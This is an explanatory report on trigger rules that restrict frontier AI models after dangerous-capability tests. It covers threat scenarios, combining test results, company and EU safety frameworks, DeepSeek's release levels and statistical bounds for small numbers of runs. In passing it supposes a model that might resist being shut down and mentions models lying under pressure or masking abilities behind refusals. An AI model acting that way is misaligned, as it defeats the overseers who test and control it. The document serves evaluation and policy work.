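# Trigger rules for restricting frontier AI models after worst-case tests

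## What a trigger rule decides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into a company's network unaided. A trigger rule, which the developer or a regulator writes before testing starts, specifies which restrictions follow from which test results. These restrictions can limit the model's release, access to it, its use inside the developer's company or its further training.

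These rules depend on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds.

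In September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the group's earlier name, ARC Evals, proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities their protections could handle and when they would stop. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put version 1.0 of such a policy into effect that same month. In its tests of autonomous action, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold once it passed half the tasks. The company has rewritten the policy several times since. The main chapters of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, cover a safety roadmap and risk reports.

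### From severe harm to a test score

A trigger rule restricts a model based on a test score, because nobody can wait to observe the severe harm that people fear. Policy writers name an ability that would make the harm likely (the capability threshold), pick a test that stands in for that ability, and set the score at which a restriction applies (the trigger line).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The AI model's share is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and the model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%. Expected harm then rises from $10 million to $20 million a year, and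 the model accounts for the extra $10 million.

Real figures are much harder to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number. This is why most policies base their triggers on capability instead of harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defends capability as a compromise between risk, which developers can hardly estimate directly, and the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly.

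In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) works through the rest of the chain for chemical and biological weapons. His capability threshold is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance (for instance, greater than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The ideal test would give determined people without expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead have participants work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, which is still slow and expensive, or quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote. A model that does badly on a quiz probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but a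 model that does well might not be able to either, because a quiz is far easier than advising a real attempt.

The restriction comes last in the chain. In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose model has the ability may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

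Under a simpler, hypothetical policy, a developer must restrict a model if it completes a certain hazardous task in more than 10% of runs in its worst-case setting. That setting is the most dangerous combination that testers find among the model settings, tools and attackers that the policy requires them to consider. The 10% trigger line is a share of test runs, whereas Karnofsky's 10% is the chance that a real attacker succeeds, and simple arithmetic can't convert one into the other.

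### Why the rule comes before the test

If no one chose a threshold before the test and the model completed the task in 12% of runs, a developer with a launch date could argue that 15% had always been the sensible threshold, and a critic of the company could argue equally well for 5%. For this reason, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, recommends that developers register their decision criteria in advance, as medical researchers do for drug trials. The Frontier Model Forum also stresses a practical reason. Safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build, so it is too late for a developer to first learn from the test result that it needs them.

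Karnofsky also argues that people who think the danger is close and people who think it is remote can accept the same rule, because the second group expects it to require little beyond the testing. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. METR made the same argument a year earlier, but he helped frame it, so it is hardly independent support. The argument holds only if the tests are accurate, as METR pointed out.

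Karnofsky expects that many of the evaluations in use when he wrote could look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning, which would leave a developer that couldn't revise its thresholds committed to a mistake. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a way to correct such mistakes. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and only then examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training.

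### Searching for a failure and estimating its rate

In an adversarial search, testers look for any prompt, tool or piece of extra training that brings out a dangerous behaviour. Red teams, groups of people who attack a model to find its failures, do this by hand, and programs can do it automatically. A success that the testers can reproduce shows that the behaviour is possible. According to Kaur, if the procedure would give a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, so a 5% false-positive chance multiplies them by 20.

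However, an expert's search for a behaviour cannot show how often users will meet it. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts them as a single trial. If three of the prompts succeed, users will not necessarily meet the behaviour 3% of the time, because the expert was steering towards it.

To measure a frequency, testers need a representative sample, meaning test cases drawn so that their failure rate estimates the rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers some evidence that this works. The study compared estimates from a uniform sample of real traffic with estimates from deliberately challenging prompts, and checked both against the rates after release. The traffic sample gave better estimates in six of nine categories of disallowed content. These were all four categories whose rates changed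 by a factor of 1.5 or more and two of the five whose rates changed less. The advantage is modest across nine categories, but it is concentrated where a developer would most want accurate estimates.

A representative sample is poor at detecting rare behaviour. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, while a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise separates finding severe failures from estimating how probable they are, and reports that existing sampling methods lack resolution for the rare ones. Ordinary traffic may also contain few skilled attackers, who are the users who matter most for severe harm.

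Many published safety tests use a fixed list of attack prompts. Such a list is a weak search because it does not adapt to the model, and it is not a representative sample because it was not drawn from real use. Kaur compared two widely used lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A clean result on the list puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless some further assumption links the test prompts to real ones. Kaur concedes that the comparison covers only ordinary queries. The lists might closely resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

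Small changes in a query's wording can also change the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated 25 rewrites of each harmful query and estimated how often the model gave a harmful answer to each version. The estimates varied between versions with the same meaning, and the paper concludes that the estimate for a single query does not show how the model behaves in general.

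The hypothetical policy requires both methods. Testers first search for the worst-case setting, then run the task there repeatedly and count how often the model completes it. The resulting percentage applies only to that setting, and a developer who quoted it as the rate in ordinary use would be wrong, probably by a lot.

### Three outcomes and two errors

In the first round of testing, the model completes the hazardous task in 2 of 30 runs, or 6.7%. This is below the 10% threshold, but it doesn't settle whether the model meets the policy, which concerns how often the model would complete the task over many more runs.

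A trigger rule therefore has to allow for three outcomes. The developer clears the model if the evidence shows it is below the trigger line, restricts it if the evidence shows it is above the line, and treats the result as unresolved if the evidence shows neither. Unresolved results are not rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model to be over a threshold. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. If he is right, clearing a model has to mean that the evidence meets a standard the developer chose beforehand, not that the capability has been proved absent.

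The standard for restricting a model depends on the harm from two possible errors, releasing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one. Releasing a dangerous model can cause severe harm, while restricting a safe one can deprive people of its benefits. METR noted in 2023 that the abilities useful for bioweapons will probably arrive together with abilities useful for medical research, and it worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

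Kaur shows how the release standard depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let L be the harm of releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are no higher than 1 to L. If a regulator considers a dangerous release a hundred times worse than a delay, L is 100, and the probability of danger must fall to about 1%. Starting from even odds, the test results would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. People will disagree about L, and no test can settle that disagreement, but using the formula requires stating a value. The formula also shows that a policy of treating every unresolved result as clear gives very little weight to the harm of a dangerous release.

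### Four gaps between the score and the danger

A model can score below the trigger threshold and still be dangerous enough to restrict. This can happen for four reasons: the test had too few runs, the testers didn't elicit the model's full capabilities, those capabilities have grown since the test, or the model is now used differently.

The gap caused by too few runs is the easiest to calculate. A model that completes the task in 10% of runs on average will complete it two or fewer times in 30 runs about 41% of the time. A policy can allow for this gap with a statistical margin, and more runs make it smaller.

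Running a test more times does not fix incomplete elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, and an ability that stays hidden in 30 runs of a poor setup will mostly stay hidden in 3,000. The model might succeed with another prompt, better tools or further training. Safety training can also mask an ability, since a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers. Testers can check an elicitation procedure by measuring how often it succeeds on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report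 the success rate. Karnofsky warns that a test can also overstate the danger, because a model may score well by having memorised similar tasks.

Growth in a model's capabilities since the test matters because developers keep training models and giving them new tools. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. The company aimed to have its tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model could not reach the capabilities being tested for between rounds.

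A model can become more dangerous without changing if people use it differently. In Anterola and colleagues' formula, expected harm rises with the number of attempts, even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. The formula also multiplies harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. This factor is 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's servers, lower for one limited to vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 once anyone can download the weights, copy them and remove the safeguards. So a score that justified release to vetted customers may not justify release to everyone.

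The developer in the example has 2 completions in 30 runs and a trigger line of 10%, and its worst-case setting is only the worst its testers have found so far. It must decide whether to release the model, restrict it, or test further and, if it tests further, who may use the model in the meantime.

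## Setting the score that triggers restrictions

In the example, the developer's model completed the hazardous task in 2 of 30 runs, and the policy's trigger line was 10%. The developer would probably have to restrict the model if the line were 1%, but could clear it without hesitation if the line were 50%. Policy writers therefore need to justify choosing 10%, starting from the harm they want to prevent.

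### From a threat to a number

Policy writers begin with a threat scenario, a specific account of who would cause the harm and how. Suppose the policy concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the scenario, a small gang with ordinary computer skills attacks a mid-sized company. The gang has to get onto one employee's laptop, move from there to the server that controls everyone's accounts, and lock the files before the staff notice.

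The policy writers then ask which step an AI model would make easier. The gang can already buy stolen passwords to get onto the laptop and rent the software that locks the files. Moving through the network takes skill that it lacks and can't easily hire, so the policy writers build their test around that step. Testers set up a copy of a typical company network and give the model control of one laptop. A run completes the hazardous task if the model takes over the account server within a day.

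A score on such a test means little without a human baseline. Suppose novices with the gang's level of skill, using a search engine but no AI model, take over the server in 1% of attempts, and professional security testers do so in 60%. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs is then ten times as successful as the novices but far less successful than the professionals. If the novices had managed 9%, the same model would add almost nothing to their abilities, and restricting it would prevent very little crime. Ideally, testers would also measure novices working with the model, because a person can help a model that gets stuck or misdirect it.

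Suppose the policy writers believe that a gang can attack about seven companies before the police catch up, and they won't release a model that makes such a gang more likely than not to break into at least one. The exact threshold is then a 9.4% success rate per attack, which they round to 10%. At 10%, a gang that attacks seven companies has a 52% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9⁷).

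The calculation is simple, but its inputs are guesses. If a gang could attack twenty companies, the threshold would fall to 3.4%, and if it could attack only three, the threshold would rise to 21%. The model's score of 6.7% would trigger restrictions in the first case but not in the second. The calculation also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently and that the simulated network is as hard to take over as a real one. Real companies employ people who remove intruders, so a simulation without them makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The policy writers may also have chosen the wrong attacker. A state intelligence service needs no help moving through a network, but it might want help finding undiscovered software flaws.

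Writing down the chain of reasoning is still worthwhile. A critic who thinks gangs attack twenty companies can say so, and everyone can work out the trigger score that would follow.

### When several tests disagree

Developers often run more than one test for the same threat, and the results sometimes conflict. Suppose another hypothetical model has taken three tests, each measuring a different ability that helps with a ransomware attack. The scores are invented, and each comes from so many runs that chance hardly affects it.

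| Test | Model's score | Trigger line |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee into handing over a password | 40% | 25% |
| Taking over the network from one laptop | 7% | 10% |
| Avoiding detection by security staff | 30% | 20% |

If any one test is enough to trigger the restriction, the developer must restrict this model, because it exceeds the threshold on two. If the model has to reach the threshold on all three, the developer may release it, because its network score is too low. If the rule leaves the decision to experts, they could decide either way. One expert might say that network skill is what gangs lack and that this model doesn't supply it. Another might point out that 7% is close to 10% and that the other two scores are well above their thresholds.

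The second expert's case is stronger than it first appears. If the three steps succeed independently, the model gets through all of them in 0.84% of attempts (0.40 × 0.07 × 0.30). A model exactly on all three lines would get through in only 0.5% of attempts. A rule that restricts only models that reach all three lines would restrict the weaker model and release the stronger one. Testing the attack from start to finish would avoid this mistake, but full attacks succeed so rarely that testers would need many runs.

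The choice of rule also changes how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a safe model and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one, and the errors are independent. If one positive test is enough to trigger restrictions, the developer wrongly restricts 14% of safe models and misses 0.8% of dangerous ones. If all three must be positive, the developer wrongly restricts only 1 in 8,000 safe models but misses 49% of dangerous ones. In practice the errors will rarely be independent. A poor prompt or a broken tool can lower a model's scores on all three tests at once, so the 0.8% figure is too low.

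Restricting a model that reaches the trigger score on any one test makes sense when the tests cover separate routes to harm, or when they measure the same ability in different ways and any of them might miss it. Requiring the trigger score on every test makes sense when the tests cover steps in a single attack, every step is necessary, and attackers have no other way to complete the steps the model can't do. The gang in the example can buy a stolen password, so a model that fails at tricking employees could still help it carry out the attack.

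Whoever chooses the tests also has some control over the outcome. Adding a test makes a policy stricter if reaching the trigger score on any one test is enough to restrict the model, and more lenient if the model must reach it on every test. A developer could loosen an all-tests rule without changing any trigger score by adding a hard test that its model is sure to fail.

### What the companies' policies specify

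Most company policies contain far fewer numbers than this example. They describe thresholds in words, and staff decide which results meet them. In the policies METR surveyed, developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and to strengthening safeguards if it is, which implies some kind of alert line below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels". For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company's early-warning tests have a separate "alert threshold". A model that crosses it may reach the critical level "before the evaluations are run again". In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.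 The framework gives no scores, so readers cannot tell from it how far apart the two are.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model is at High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and at Critical if it could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores which suggest that a model may have reached a level, but an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs those scores together with other evidence, so they work more as alerts than as automatic triggers.

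Anthropic has moved away from fixed scores. Its 2023 policy based thresholds on how many tasks a model passed, but the current one describes them in words. For example, it separates help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. In its risk reports, the company argues where each model stands relative to the thresholds. In 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them.

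Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 came closest to a rule that all tests must agree. Meta wrote threat scenarios, listed the enabling capabilities each one needs, and treated a model as able to carry out a scenario only if it had all of them. To reach the critical level, the model also had to "uniquely enable" the scenario. Requiring every capability works only if the list leaves out whatever attackers can get without the model. If Meta's list for ransomware included "obtaining an employee's password", a model that excelled at everything else could still fall short, even though a gang could buy passwords from another criminal.

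xAI did publish numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a target for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry: the model should answer "less than 1 out of 20" of them. For loss of control, it called for a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. Anyone can check a result against these limits, which is a real advantage over a paragraph of description.

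But both numbers limit how often the model misbehaves on a test, rather than what it is able to do. The 1-in-20 limit measures how well the safeguards work on a particular list of questions, and an attacker can reword a question and ask again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, twenty rewordings would get at least one answer 64% of the time. The MASK limit is looser still, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet it. A precise limit needs a justification as much as a vague one does, and even a simple justification depends on many assumptions, as the ransomware example shows.

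### Measurable tiers in the EU Code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable criteria but doesn't supply the measurements. Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter covers how a provider decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The Code defines a systemic risk as a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Every signatory must assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

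For each of these, the provider has to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do. The provider may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider then compares the model with the tiers, allowing a safety margin that must cover growth in capabilities after the test, incomplete elicitation and safeguards that fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must act, for instance by restricting the model or withholding it.

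The Code lets each provider choose which test to use, where the tiers lie, how wide the margin should be and how much risk is acceptable. On the network test, one provider might put a tier at 10% and start restricting models at 5%, while another puts it at 40% and starts at 38%. Both tiers are measurable and both have a margin. Each provider would have to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office, but the office couldn't determine from the Code's text which one to reject.

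METR (2025) drew up a sample framework based mainly on this chapter of the Code. It has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on estimating when models will reach higher tiers, and it mixes example wording with placeholders. A company can copy much of the structure but has to supply the numbers itself.

Because the provider must keep a tier that its models haven't reached, it must add a higher one when a model passes the highest tier. This ensures that the scale still has a higher tier as models become dangerous, but it could also let the provider raise the score that triggers restrictions. To prevent this, the safeguards attached to the old tier have to stay in force.

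### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that makes its model weights public, instead compares each new model with those of its competitors. Its interest in the question is recent. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety tests before release. Other Chinese companies were not doing much better. An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

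On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*. The summary is twelve pages long, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek had also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro-0813 model, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published on November 25.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which closely match the four areas in the EU Code. Before a release, testers ask three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Inclination matters because a model that can deceive people, for example, is not necessarily inclined to do so (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

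DeepSeek sorts models into levels by comparing them with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers. It does this separately for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at cyberattacks can be placed in a high level for cyberattacks alone. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* together give the following conditions for publishing weights.

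| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against the company's red lines, apply safeguards, obtain committee approval and consider releasing in stages |
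| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show and document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and obtain committee approval |

A red line marks the risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes the safety margin as the distance between that limit and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, the company won't release the model. Its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

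The margin is the hardest part of the policy to check. DeepSeek's staff record it in internal documents, and the committee that approves publication at L2 and L3 draws its seven or more members from inside the company, including the product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company acknowledging that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. The strictness of the margin therefore depends on the people who decide where the lines are and what distance from them is sufficient.

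DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API (the interface other programs use to access the model), and approval for either does not carry over to the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says that models intended for download must also be tested without the safeguards that DeepSeek adds to its online service. IT之家 mentions this test only among the conditions for L2, but 刘 agrees with TechNode that it applies to every model intended for download.

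This is the right condition to test, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't affect a copy running on someone else's. Suppose a model completes the network test in 1% of runs with the filter on and 12% with it off. Only the 12% is relevant to what a person could do with the weights. Even that may be too low, because the model's own safety training stays in place during the test, and anyone who has the weights can undo it. An error here is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

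### When the line moves with competitors

Comparing a model with its rivals avoids the hardest part of setting a trigger line, which is estimating how many attacks a gang can afford and how much harm a 7% success rate would do. DeepSeek only has to give two models the same test and see which does better. There is also a sensible argument for the comparison. If anyone can already download a model that completes the network test in 8% of runs, keeping a 7% model private probably won't stop many gangs.

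METR (2025) includes a similar exception in its sample framework. Certain protections against the theft of unreleased weights apply only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model, presumably because a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free.

But a model can change level without being modified. Suppose the strongest downloadable model completes the network test in 4% of runs and the leading closed model in 12%. A new model that completes it in 7% is at L2, so it needs committee approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that reaches 8%, the 7% model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval. If the leading closed model reaches a 40% completion rate, a later model at 30% is still only at L2, although it completes the task three times as often as the hypothetical policy's fixed line allows.

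Two companies with this kind of policy could also raise each other's thresholds. If one gets approval and publishes a model slightly stronger than the strongest downloadable one, that model becomes the new reference, and the other company can then publish anything weaker at L1. Freely available models could keep getting more dangerous this way without either company breaking its own rules.

DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to prevent this. At L2 and L3, the company has to compare the remaining risk with a limit that needn't move when rivals improve, so the policy is more than a promise to stay behind the competition. The weak point is L1, which doesn't require the additional red-line analysis. If the strongest downloadable model were over a red line, a slightly weaker model could be over it too and still qualify for L1. Only the ordinary safety assessment could then prevent its release.

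The argument that another dangerous model adds little harm when one is already available is also weaker than it sounds. The new model might be cheaper to run or easier to use, which would increase the number of attempts to cause harm and therefore the expected harm. The argument hardly works for loss of control. If one company's model might resist being shut down, a second company's model that might do the same creates another chance for something to go wrong.

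The comparison also requires equally good tests of both models, which is difficult when one of them belongs to a competitor. A closed model may refuse a hazardous task because of filters that an outside tester can't switch off, so it scores lower than it could. DeepSeek's own model would then appear to reach the frontier before it had, which would lead to more restriction. Poor elicitation of DeepSeek's own model would instead place it in too low a level.

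OpenAI's framework compares models against a fixed baseline. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases don't change the threshold. However, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition can still loosen the restrictions that apply once a model reaches that level.

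Comparing a model with its rivals is useful for setting an alert line, because a model that beats everything anyone can download deserves a closer look, whatever its absolute score. But the comparison is a poor basis for a trigger line, because a ransomware attack does no less harm when a competitor's model gets better at carrying one out.

### Expert judgement and fixed scores

Most of these policies leave the final decision to people, for good reasons. A test can become useless after the policy is written but before the model is tested, and existing tests may not cover a new kind of attack. A score also leaves out much of what testers learn by reading what the model did.

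The model failed the network test in 28 of 30 runs, for a score of 6.7%. An expert who reads the records might find that in 12 of those failures a tool crashed when the model was one command away from taking over the server. A rule based only on the score would still count those runs as failures, although they are evidence that the model is more capable than 6.7% suggests. The expert might also find that both successes depended on a password that someone had carelessly left in a file on the simulated network, which would mean the score overstates the model's ability. The decision about whether to restrict the model should take either finding into account.

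Experts can always find a flaw in a test. After a bad result, a company's staff might search hard for flaws that raised the score, such as forgotten passwords, and not at all for flaws that lowered it, such as crashed tools. They could do this without being dishonest, because a description such as "meaningful help to a novice" is vague enough to allow some leeway. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow safety commitments they wrote themselves when those commitments conflict with commercial interests. If a company decides what a threshold means after seeing the score, that threshold constrains it no more than one chosen after the test.

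Experts can do much of their work before the test. They can decide that testers will repeat any run in which a tool crashes, that a success won't count if it relied on a password left in the test environment by mistake, and that two people who don't know the total score will read every record. They can also write down what other evidence would be enough to restrict a model that scores below the threshold. Some surprises will remain, and deciding whether experts may then override the score in both directions or only towards more caution means deciding who has the power to release the model.

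In the crashed-tools case, testers would repeat the 12 runs. If the model completed 3 of them, its result would rise from 2 of 30 to 5 of 30, or 16.7%, which is above the trigger line. An expert would still decide whether to repeat the runs, but would have done so before anyone knew whether the decision would help or delay the launch.

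## How much margin a small number of test runs needs

The model in the example completed the network task in 2 of 30 runs, or 6.7%. Another 30 runs on the same network might produce no completions, or five, because a model doesn't make the same choices every time. So before comparing 6.7% with the 10% trigger line, the developer has to work out which underlying success rates could plausibly have produced that result. The statistical margin is the allowance the developer makes for this uncertainty.

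### The exact bound

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Take a possible success rate and calculate how often 30 runs would produce two completions or fewer. At a rate of 10% this happens 41% of the time, so the result gives little reason to rule out 10%. At 15% it happens 15% of the time, and at 19.5% only 5% of the time. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%, which is the value of U that solves

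(1 − U)³⁰ + 30U(1 − U)²⁹ + 435U²(1 − U)²⁸ = 0.05

The lower bound comes from the same calculation in reverse. If the model's real rate were 1.2%, 30 runs would produce two or more completions only 5% of the time. The result fits any rate between about 1.2% and 19.5%, and the 10% line is well inside that range. For the gang that attacks seven companies, the chance of at least one break-in could be anywhere from 8% to 78%. The same result would be enough to show that the model is over a trigger line of 1% or under one of 50%.

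Each of these bounds has its own 5% chance of error. Many papers instead give a two-sided interval, which is wider (0.8% to 22.1% here) because it splits the 5% between the two ends. A policy that specifies only "95% confidence" lets the developer choose between one-sided bounds and a two-sided interval after seeing the result.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars on AI evaluations come from a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that researchers commonly highlighted the highest score without testing whether its lead was more than noise, and recommended the textbook formula for standard error. For a score s from n questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This treats the average score as following a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is a good approximation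 for an evaluation with thousands of questions.

For 2 completions in 30 runs, the normal approximation gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and an interval from −2.3% to 15.6%. The lower end is impossible because a success rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. The one-sided normal bound is 14.2%, compared with 19.5% for the exact one. If the model had completed none of the 30 runs, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, implying that the model could never succeed. The exact upper bound in that case is 9.5%. The formula fails worst when there are no completions, which is also the result a developer would most like to publish and so has the most reason to misuse the formula for.

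Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generated 80,000 sets of simulated test results with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. The exact method is valid at any size, but its intervals are wider than they need to be. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 2 in 30, these give similar upper bounds of 18.3% and 18.9%.

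### How many runs it takes to clear a model

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance of failing 29 runs in a row (0.9²⁹) and a 5.2% chance of failing 28. The developer therefore needs at least 29 runs with no successes to get the upper bound below 10%. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 46 runs in total, and if it succeeds twice, 61.

| Runs | Most completions that still clear the model | Highest score that clears it | Chance of clearing a model whose real rate is 5% |
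|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 2.2% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 41% |
| 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 80% |

With 61 runs, the model has to score 6.7 percentage points below the trigger line, and with 200 runs only 4 points below. The last column shows how often a test would fail to clear a safe model. A model at 5% is safe by the policy's standard, but a 29-run test would fail to clear it more than three times out of four. Paying for 200 runs might cost the developer less than holding back a safe model.

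*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact method to a simulated control task, has a similar table for a 5% line at 90% confidence. Clearing that line takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

Lower lines need far more runs. If there are no completions, showing that the rate is below p takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, or about 3 / p. That is 299 runs for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Even 299 clean runs do little to distinguish a model with a 1% failure rate from a somewhat safer one. By Kaur's calculation, it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from a 1% failure rate towards a 0.5% rate. For failures much rarer than that, a developer needs methods other than counting failures in test runs.

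In the example, 31 more runs without a completion would bring the total to 2 completions in 61 runs and clear the model. A model with a real completion rate of 5% would have no completions in 31 runs about 20% of the time. But the developer can't keep adding runs until the bound falls below the line, because each extra check of the results is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck.

A clean record also has to match the way attackers would use the model. Testers sometimes split a long task into milestones and start the model at each one, since few models finish the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean record from such tests can establish. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model fails all ten runs at each. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5%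 confidence that the attacker has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the attacker keeps their progress, it shows this for only 10 attempts. A gang that still controls the laptop after a failed attempt on the server is closer to the second situation. Both figures assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

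### Who has to prove what

With 30 runs and a 10% line, the exact upper bound is below 10% only if the model has no completions, and the exact lower bound is above 10% only if it has seven or more. One to six completions neither clear the model nor show that it is dangerous, so the policy has to specify what happens in that range.

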